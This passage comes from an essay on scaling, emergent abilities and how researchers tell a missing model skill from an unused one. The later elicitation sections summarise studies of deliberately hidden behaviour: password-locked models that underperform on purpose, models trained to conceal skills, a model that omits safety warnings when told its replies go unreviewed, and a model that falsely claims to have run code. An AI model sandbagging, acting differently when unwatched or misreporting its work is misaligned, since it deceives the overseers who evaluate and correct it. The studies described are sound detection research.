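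Gwern's explanation was that neural networks first learn whatever reduces the loss most easily, such as memorised phrases and surface patterns. For addition, the easiest solution is a table of stored answers. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a network can store that many, perhaps in less space than a general method for adding would take. But there are a trillion sums of two numbers below a million. As the training text includes more kinds of sums, the table grows too large, and at some point the most compact way to predict the answers is to add.

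If that is how it happens, the large model would have something the small one lacked, so "noise removal" is the wrong description. Correcting the errors in a table of sums would not supply the sums missing from it.

nostalgebraist agreed with more of this than one might expect. nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling as developers spent more, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities, since predicting a textbook on advanced geometry perfectly requires knowing the geometry. The disagreement was over whether an affordable increase in scale would make models noticeably smarter. The valuable abilities might all depend on the last sliver of loss. For Gwern, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had already answered this, but janus's translation experiments suggested that some of GPT-3's apparent learning from examples was only better recognition of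 the task.

Other comparisons between the two models fit either account. Gwern had to read 50 to 100 poems by the largest GPT-2 to find one worth showing, but only about five by GPT-3. The improvement could come from new abilities or from fewer blunders per poem. janus offered a clearer case in a reply to nostalgebraist's draft. GPT-2 could imitate difficult prose styles but often lost track of where objects were. GPT-3 had little trouble with this, though a reader of GPT-2's output might have concluded that language models would always have the problem.

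Gwern's essay has turned out to be the better forecast. nostalgebraist expected larger models to stay comparatively weak at abstract reasoning and thought little would come of them, but models now prove long-open theorems. However, those models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

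The only sudden jump in ability nostalgebraist knew of when writing the draft was GPT-3's arithmetic. An addendum from November 2021 mentions more, from early results of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Scores on two of the tasks its organisers presented rose smoothly with model size, while scores on two others stayed flat until about 100 billion parameters and then rose sharply. Researchers came to call such jumps *emergence*, and many took them as evidence that scale adds abilities.

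Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often produces the apparent jump in ability. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises, the share of complete answers the model gets right follows a very different curve from the share of digits it gets right.

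| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model that goes from 50% to 70% accuracy per digit has improved a lot, but on a small test that requires every digit to be right, both versions look close to useless. When accuracy then rises from 70% to 90%, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench occurred under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the correct option ranked first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked mostly gradual. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Two years earlier, nostalgebraist had made much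 the same point on a small scale with a ranking of presidents.

One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. The AI researcher Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergence, pointed out in *Common Arguments Regarding Emergent Abilities* (2023) that one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Partial credit shows that a model was getting closer, but a user who needs the correct sum still sees the ability appear only when the model gets every digit right.

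Another reply is that some jumps remain when the score is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test results against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, even under scores that gave partial credit, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

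If a jump in accuracy becomes a smooth curve under a finer score, neither the jump nor the curve shows whether the model gained new abilities. Accuracy per digit could rise because a model makes fewer slips while using the same method of addition. It could also rise because the model first learns to add without carrying, then to carry once, then to carry across several columns, getting a few more digits right at each stage. Distinguishing these cases requires checking which sums the smaller model gets wrong. If its errors are random, they can fairly be described as noise, but if it fails on every sum with a double carry, it lacks part of the method.

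### What a small drop in loss can buy

Loss itself changes slowly as models grow, which makes it odd that abilities should change so much. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, explain this with a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs. For one family of models the law is

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

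where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.61 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, since a writer could often have chosen any of several next words. No model can get below it. The other two terms are the *excess loss*, which a better model could avoid.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the equation gives a loss of 2.10, of which 0.49 is avoidable excess. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold lowers the loss by only 12%, to 1.86, but halves the excess to 0.25.

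Arora and Goyal illustrate avoidable loss with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has one bit of excess loss on that question, because the reader has no uncertainty. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them will have excess loss in many places.

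To make this precise, Arora and Goyal divide text into pieces, each from a paragraph to a few pages long. They assume that understanding a piece takes *k* skills, which nature draws at random from a very long list, and that multiple-choice questions about the piece can test whether a model has understood it. The model's *competence* at a skill is then

competence = 1 − error rate,

where the error rate is its average error on questions about pieces that need the skill. Competence is therefore a fraction, and a model can be 60% competent at resolving pronouns. If the model gets a question wrong, the error counts against every skill the piece needs, even though only one of them may have let it down.

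A low average error doesn't guarantee that a model is good at most skills. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of pieces of text, those could in principle all be pieces that need the same few skills. Arora and Goyal prove that when skills combine at random, there is a limit on the error rate for most skills. If each piece needs eight skills, their basic theorem guarantees that for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most about 31% of the pieces that need the skill. If each piece needs sixteen, the limit falls to about 24%. These are worst cases, so the true error rates may be much lower. The theory also suggests that complex text teaches more than simple text at the same loss, because each piece uses more skills.

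If a model makes mistakes on 10% of pieces of text and the pieces are joined in random pairs, roughly 20% of the pairs will contain a mistake. A larger model with half the excess loss makes mistakes on about 5% of pieces and roughly 10% of pairs. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller one had for single skills. In general, dividing the excess loss by *m* extends the guarantee from single skills to combinations of *m* skills.

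Under the scaling law, a tenfold increase in parameters and data is enough for a model to handle pairs of skills, a hundredfold increase for groups of four, and a thousandfold increase for groups of eight. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 10^27 possible groups of eight. A training set of ten trillion (10^13) tokens can't contain more than a tiny fraction of the groups the model can handle.

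Under this theory, each of the older accounts is partly right. Each skill improves gradually, as nostalgebraist thought, with no moment at which the model acquires it. But removing noise lets a larger model use eight skills together in a combination that nobody has written down, which the smaller model effectively couldn't do.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Arora and Goyal suppose that a fixed list of skills exists, that texts draw on them at random, and that errors on the multiple-choice questions closely track excess loss. They also assume the scaling law holds. Real skills tend to occur together. A text that needs integration by parts nearly always needs algebra too, so mistakes can concentrate in one subject more easily than the theorem allows. The guarantees cover only text like the training data and don't identify which skills will lag behind.

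For latent skills, the form of the questions matters most. They are clearly marked and have one right answer, so the model hardly has to work out what to do. But in ordinary text, even a model with no excess loss would guess at the pencil problem as often as the text's writers did. Lower loss should therefore make execution more accurate without making the model use its best skill every time.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

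Facts are easier to study than skills because it is easy to check whether a model produced the right name or date. When a model fails to produce it, the model may not have stored the fact during pretraining, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

In *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stored but failed to express. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model and sorted them into right and wrong. They defined the model's knowledge of a question as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. For example, three right answers and four wrong ones make 12 pairs, and if the model ranks the right answer higher in nine of them, its knowledge of the question is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

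Gekhman and colleagues computed the score in two ways. To measure *external* knowledge, they used the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. To measure *internal* knowledge, they trained a small classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Internal knowledge was higher in all three models, by a relative 40% on average (for example, 0.84 instead of 0.60). For some questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to supply it.

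Repeated sampling would have classed those facts as missing. But recognising an answer is easier than producing it: people who can't name a capital city can often pick it out of a list. The classifier may also have learned general signs of a plausible answer from its training examples. The gap is good evidence that models hold usable information they don't express, but perhaps weaker evidence that all of this information amounts to knowing the fact. Since the three models were of similar size, the study doesn't show how the gap changes with scale.

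*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares models of very different strength. The researchers built a set of facts from Wikipedia and collected about 4 million responses from 13 models. For each model, they classified each fact by whether the model had stored it and, if so, whether the model could recall it directly, only after writing out some reasoning, or not at all. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Most of their errors were failures to recall facts they had stored.

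These failures were more common for obscure facts and for questions that reversed a fact, as when a model can name the composer of a little-known opera but can't name the opera when given the composer. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of the failures. The researchers concluded that future gains may depend less on scale than on better use of what models have already stored.

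More pretraining therefore helps models store more well-documented facts until they have stored nearly all of them. On this test, the strongest models could gain at most a few percentage points in storage. However, models are especially likely to store facts from Wikipedia, because developers nearly always train on it and other websites repeat much of what it contains. A larger model may still store more of the rarer facts, such as a result that appears once in an old technical report.

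Scale probably helps recall as well. In the presidents test, improvement often meant that a name already in the top ten moved up to first place, which is a gain in recall. Obscure facts are hard to recall at least partly because they appear in few contexts in the training text, and more varied text would add contexts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* adds that reasoning before answering can also recover such facts, without further pretraining.

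### OpenAI's loss data

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much the leading laboratories' base models were improving. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor of data, and most other techniques as ways of using the intelligence that results. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure that AI developers could use to agree on limits.

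The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

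In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka took the data as confirmation that pretraining hasn't stalled. That is plainly true of 2026. For the years before, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same graph differently, noting in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

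The sharp bend in 2026 may be delayed progress released all at once, which looks like acceleration on a graph of release dates. A forum user called gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research together. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, Toby Ord's suspicion that the bend is a measurement artefact. OpenAI does admit that its held-out sample is small. A change in how models split text into tokens could also distort the early part of the record. If GPT-4o uses longer tokens than GPT-4, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so an uncorrected loss per token would hide some of the improvement between the two models.

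### Objections to loss as a measure

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists three objections: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering the training mix or the test format, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code.

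The evidence for the first objection is that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The OpenAI models in the comparison differ more.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

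o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which didn't have the reasoning training of o1 and o3, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. More pretraining does seem to have bought general ability, then, but over this period reinforcement learning bought more of it.

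In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki had already named himself, including that loss doesn't measure advances outside pretraining and that nobody knows how low it can go. They add an example of how a developer could game the measure. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

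The unknown floor makes it hard to infer abilities from a loss curve. In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence depends on excess loss, the amount above the floor, but OpenAI's figures give only total loss. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, total loss fell by 0.15. If the floor for this code is 0.40, excess loss fell by 29%. If the floor is 0.65, it fell by 58%, and the theory would predict a much larger gain in competence.

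Loss and ability have also diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss data break sharply from their earlier trend in 2026, but two indices of capability don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note of December 5 in which METR suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss scores each prediction with the preceding text supplied, so it doesn't measure what a model can achieve by writing at length before it answers.

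The indices did start rising faster earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the same kind of reinforcement learning later.

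All of these comparisons miss part of what pretraining contributes, because a better base model also gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but did not get that further training, so its score of 137 probably understates what the same base model could have achieved.

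## How can a missing skill be told from an unused one?

A result like GPT-4.5's 137 shows what a model did under one set of conditions. When a model scores badly, a researcher can change the conditions and test it again, for example by rewording the prompt, sampling more answers, supplying a calculator or training the model a little further. Changes that give the model more help make it more likely to succeed, but its success is then weaker evidence of what it could do before.

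### Rewording the prompt

The easiest test is to reword the prompt. Gwern's page *GPT 3* collects cases in which GPT-3 failed a task and then did well with better wording. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 first scored below chance, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Its arithmetic improved greatly when people put commas in the numbers, because of how the model splits digits into tokens.

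Gwern concluded that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". One successful prompt shows that the model has the skill, but even after a hundred failures, another prompt might work. An IQ test has the same asymmetry, since a child can easily fail one on purpose but is very unlikely to ace one by accident.

A success can also mislead, because the prompt may have supplied the method or the researcher may have tried so many prompts that one scored well by luck. On ten yes-or-no questions, guessing gets at least seven right 17% of the time. If a researcher tries 20 prompts on a model that only guesses, the best of them will reach that score about 98% of the time. The best prompt therefore needs testing on a larger set of new questions. On 100 questions, guessing gets 70 or more right about once in 25,000 tries.

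### Making the test less demanding

Even a well-worded test requires a model to interpret the question and answer in the right form, as well as to have the skill being measured. Developmental psychologists call these extra challenges *task demands*. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) examined whether task demands hinder weaker models more than stronger ones. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a demanding and an undemanding version of each of four tasks.

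To test word prediction, Hu and Frank used a demanding version that asked the model which word was most likely to come next in a passage. In the undemanding version, they gave the model only the passage and measured the probability it gave the right word. They tested grammar in a similar way. For two kinds of reasoning, the demanding version required the model to write the answer, while the undemanding version only required it to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer.

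Models generally did better on the undemanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and number-pattern puzzles, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. It was also absent in the Pythia models, possibly because they were trained on about a tenth as much text. Hu and Frank then tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the undemanding versions.

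However, multiple choice also raises the scores of models that lack the skill, because they can often pick the right option by chance but would almost never write the right answer by chance. Some of the gap in the reasoning tasks could therefore exist without any hidden skill. The word-prediction result doesn't have this problem, because Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the right word directly. It is good evidence that small models predict the next word better than their answers suggest when they are asked about it, and that part of what models gain with size is skill at taking tests.

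### Drawing many answers

A researcher can keep the prompt fixed, sample hundreds of answers, and look for a rare success. But with enough attempts, a model can also succeed by luck. On the pencil problem, 1,000 random four-digit guesses have about a one in ten chance of including the right answer, and 10,000 have about a two in three chance. A single correct answer among 10,000 is therefore almost no evidence of the skill unless the working is also correct.

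When a model fails every attempt, the number of attempts puts an upper limit on its likely success rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. In general, *n* failures in a row suggest a rate below about 3/*n*. This limit applies only to the prompt and sampling method used. The model may also have knowledge that it never puts into words, as with the facts that models stored but never produced in 1,000 attempts.

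### Comparing scores across many tests

Scores on other tests can also give reason to doubt that a failure reflects a missing skill. If a student gets top marks in algebra and geometry but fails trigonometry, a teacher might wonder whether the student misread the instructions. Psychologists formalise this reasoning by treating ability as a hidden variable and estimating it from several imperfect measurements. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, applied this idea to 4,395 open models and their scores on 19 kinds of reasoning task.

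In simplified form, Kearns's model has two equations:

score = loading × capability + measurement error

capability = weight × log(model size) + remainder.

The *loading* is how much a task depends on each of several capabilities. The second equation reflects that larger models are usually more capable, while the remainder allows two models of the same size to differ. The measurement error covers anything peculiar to one test, such as confusing instructions. Kearns also corrected for guessing, so on a test with five options per question, a score of 20% counts as no skill and 60% counts as halfway between no skill and a perfect score.

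Earlier models of this kind left out size and tended to find one dominant ability that rose with it. Kearns suspected that this "ability" was mostly size itself. When the model left out both size and the correction for guessing, one hidden factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the full version, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns credits the new model with removing the dominant factor. But a version that left out size and kept the correction and its S-shaped curve gave almost the same split, so the curve was probably responsible.

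Kearns tested whether the estimated capabilities carry over to new tasks by hiding one task at a time and predicting the highest scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't account for measurement error and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

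This approach can find a score lower than a model's other results would predict, but it can't identify the cause. The model may have misunderstood the test, or it may lack a skill that only this test needs. Problems that affect every test are even harder to detect. All of Kearns's data came from multiple-choice questions, so a model that handles that format badly would simply look less capable.

### Reading and changing activations

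The tests so far all depend on a model's output. Researchers can instead examine the model's activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier like those used to find unexpressed facts in models' activations. But a probe also learns from examples, and a powerful enough one could learn to multiply from activations that encode only the two numbers, so its correct answers wouldn't prove that the model itself can multiply.

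Researchers can guard against this by measuring how hard the information is to extract as well as how accurately the probe extracts it. If the probe needs only a few examples, the model probably already represents the information in an accessible form. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) used a measure of this kind to test whether better language models make sentence structure easier to extract. Overall they did, but models across a fairly wide range of losses were indistinguishable on this measure.

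Even if the information is easy to extract, the model may not use it. A stronger test is to change the activations and see what the model does. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with small image generators. They trained the generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which had never appeared in training. With ordinary prompts, some of their five training runs learned to draw these after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. But when the researchers added a component for "blue" to the activations, all five runs could do it from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the input worked from about the same point, and no method worked earlier.

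Park and colleagues concluded that the generators first learned to vary colour and size independently, and only later learned to connect the prompt to that ability. As evidence, they took the prompt-processing part of a finished generator and put it into earlier versions of the same generator. Those versions could then draw small blue circles from about the point in training where the other methods had started to work. In a more realistic experiment with photographs of faces, the generator never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts in two million steps, but it could do so when the researchers changed its activations.

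These results are convincing because the added component supplied only the colour. The generator still had to combine that colour with a small circle, and its training data contained no small blue circles. However, the results come mostly from toy images, and the same approach has worked less well on language models. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide skills and then compared ways of recovering them. Fine-tuning worked best, prompts with a few examples worked moderately well, and changing the activations was ineffective. Failure to recover a skill by changing activations is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing.

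If researchers know which mechanism a skill needs, they can sometimes show that a model lacks the skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that models of the same size, trained from different random starting values, either solve certain tasks reliably or fail at them completely. In small models (14 to 410 million parameters), the paper traces the sudden appearance of such abilities to particular *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier tokens the network draws on. If a failing model has not formed the pattern that successful models rely on, a better prompt is unlikely to help. But researchers know the mechanism for very few skills, and a large model may be able to do the same task in more than one way.

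### Supplying tools

Giving a model a tool for one part of a task can show which part was causing the trouble. If a model solves the pencil problem with a calculator, it can work out that the problem calls for multiplying and then subtracting, but its success doesn't show that it can multiply without the calculator.

Testing a model separately with a cue and with a tool can distinguish failures to invoke a method from failures to execute it. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of math problems unaided, 50% when the prompt names the operations, and 80% with a calculator. If the cue ensures that the model invokes the right method, it executes that method correctly 50% of the time. If the calculator removes every mistake in execution, the model invokes the right method 80% of the time. The product, 0.5 × 0.8, is 0.4, which matches the unaided score. The model usually chooses the right method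 but often gets the arithmetic wrong.

In practice, neither kind of help fully separates a missing skill from an unused one. A calculator is also a hint that the problem needs calculation, so it may improve invocation too. The product would then be higher than the unaided score, which gives the researcher some warning. A model that still fails with the calculator may not understand the problem or may not know how to use the tool.

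### Training on very little

Fine-tuning can bring out skills that prompts miss, and researchers have tested this on skills they knew the models had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them on prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used.

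Fine-tuning easily brings back skills a model is known to have, so its failure is better evidence of a missing skill than a prompt's failure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning had also hidden those known skills, and it may reverse its own effects more easily than it brings out a skill that pretraining left hard to reach.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why one example can be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. Given the question "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model can already add, and one example shows it which kind of answer the user wants. More generally, if only one routine in a thousand would give a particular answer, seeing that answer supplies the ten or so bits needed to pick out that routine. Most answers supply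 far less information, so a well-chosen example can teach the model far more than a random one.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. For example, if the pretrained model scored 30% and full fine-tuning raised this to 70%, training at most 100 parameters could raise it to 50%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of the gap. The pattern held across several kinds of task and across models of different sizes and families.

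Such a small change suggests that the skill was already there, because whatever the model gains from training has to fit into those numbers. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. A larger training set doesn't raise this limit. The choice of parameters doesn't carry information about the task either, because the researchers made it at random. Two hundred characters might be enough to select a method the model already has, but they leave very little room for a new body of knowledge or a complicated procedure.

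This argument is strong, but it doesn't show that the recovered skill was impressive. A base model that knows an answer may score zero because it writes another exam question instead of answering, and a few parameters might be enough to correct that habit. The halfway figure is also the best result, not a typical one. Recovering nearly all of the gap took roughly a hundred times as many parameters, so the training could have taught the model more that was new.

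Comparing models of different sizes gives further evidence. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three versions of one model on as few as 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The version with 32 billion parameters became much better at reasoning. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such solutions. If 29 examples contained enough information to teach reasoning from scratch, one might expect the smaller models to benefit too. The larger model may instead have learned faster, but the paper rules out one version of this explanation. The large model still improved substantially when the training used an add-on with only 0.03% as many adjustable parameters.

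### Does the training teach the skill?

The main objection to all these experiments is that training can teach the skill it is meant to reveal. A model that multiplies correctly after 500 worked examples may have already known how to multiply, or it may have learned from the examples. Both cases could produce the same low score before training and the same high score after it.

Donoway and colleagues measure how much the model had to absorb on the way. Their *excess description length* (EDL) is

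EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example *i* just before it learns from that example, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum in brackets measures how surprising the training examples were as they arrived. Subtracting the surprise that would remain after training leaves the information that the model absorbed and can apply to new cases.

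Suppose a model has a loss of 8 bits on the first of ten examples and 1 bit on each of the other nine, and its final loss on new examples is 1 bit. Its losses add up to 17 bits, and ten examples at the final loss would add up to 10, so its EDL is 7 bits. If another model needs 100 examples, and its loss falls steadily from 8 bits to 1, its losses add up to 450 bits and its EDL is 350 bits. Both models end up equally good at the task, but the second absorbed 50 times as much information. If the labels were random, the EDL would be about zero, because nothing learned from them would help with new examples.

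The two cases also differ in how the information gained per example changes during training. When training brings out an existing skill, the gain is highest at the start and then falls. When training teaches a skill with several parts, the gain may first rise, because the parts learned early become useful only once the model has learned the others. Learning the answer format can obscure this pattern by producing a burst of easy gains at the start, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

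The best support for EDL comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what a model already knew. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in one notation, cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The task then showed the pattern of an existing skill. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, also found that bringing out existing knowledge took orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and that a single example was sometimes enough. But EDL depends on the training method, and it measures how much a model's predictions improved, not how they improved, so a shallow trick that happens to work could look like a latent skill.

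Another safeguard is to give the same training to a model that lacks the skill or behaviour being tested for. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) created five pairs of models to do this. In one pair, the first model warned users about obvious dangers except when the prompt said that nobody would review its replies, while the second always gave the warning. None of ten prompting methods for eliciting the hidden behaviour distinguished the models in any pair. The researchers then trained both models on 450 examples that openly showed the behaviour. When only a random 5% of the parameters could change, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it faster in all five pairs.

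Researchers could detect a difference between the two models only when that share was in a middle range. Neither model learned anything when it was too small, and both learned the behaviour when it was too large, so enough training does teach the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

Kane and colleagues also tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. It showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, but another team had found prompts that triggered it using a large automated search. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training only 5% of the parameters produced the false claims at 64% of the level reached with full training, and the other two behaviours at 0%.

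These experiments are about habits more than skills. Any of the models could write an angry reply, and the researchers tested whether it had a hidden tendency to do so. The same design should work for skills, but that needs to be tested separately. The design can also miss a hidden tendency. When the researchers compared how quickly each model learned the five behaviours, even the model with a hidden tendency to leave tasks unfinished struggled to learn that behaviour.

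### How much help is too much?

If having a skill is a matter of degree, one way to measure it is by the number of samples, examples, parameters or bits needed to bring it out. A model that needs one example is then closer to having the skill than a model that needs a thousand, and nobody has to decide exactly where teaching begins. The random-parameter results fit this view. As the researchers trained more parameters, the share of the gap they recovered followed an S-shaped curve, with no obvious point at which training stopped revealing old skills and started teaching new ones.

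The measures are not interchangeable. A single worked example can be thousands of tokens long and explain a whole method, whereas 100 16-bit parameters can hold only 1,600 bits. A model might need very few parameters but many examples to find the right values for them. Calling a skill latent without naming the measure is therefore too vague to test.

The scale also has no natural end. With enough samples, random typing will produce the answer to the pencil problem, and with enough training, almost any large network will learn to multiply. If every skill that a model could eventually reach counted as latent, the word would just mean "learnable". It is informative only if bringing out the skill takes much less effort than teaching it to a similar model that lacks it. A factor of 10 to 100, as in the experiments that taught a related skill first, is a meaningful difference.

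This comparison still leaves a hard case, in which a model has the parts of a skill but has never put them together. A model that knows its times tables and can add columns of figures, for example, needs only a short instruction to do long multiplication. Whether it already had the whole skill hardly matters for forecasting what a little training would achieve, but matters a great deal for explaining its past failures, because a model that had never assembled the method wasn't failing to use a skill it had.

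How accessible a skill is also depends on who wants to use it. A developer can easily fine-tune a model on one example, but a customer who can only write prompts may be unable to bring out the same skill.

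## Does reinforcement learning teach new skills or better use of old ones?

Developers train reasoning models on a much larger scale than one example or a few hundred parameters. They run reinforcement learning for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the resulting model solves far more problems on the first attempt than its base model does. The improvement could come from new skills or from more frequent or more accurate use of old ones.

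### How training on checkable answers works

The usual method requires problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a simplified version of the calculation for the most popular algorithm. Each attempt gets an *advantage*,

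advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation,

and the algorithm shifts the probability of the attempt's tokens in proportion to it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pencil problem and gets two right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the model gets seven right, each success has an advantage of only 0.38, while the single failure has −2.65.

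The program checks only the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful working, but careful working reaches the right answer more often. Wen and colleagues prove that, given large groups of attempts, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage if it is more likely than unsound reasoning to end in a right answer. For example, suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts and is then right 90% of the time, while its other attempts are right 20% of the time. The average advantage is 1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for the rest. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards the better method, even though nobody has labelled that method as better.

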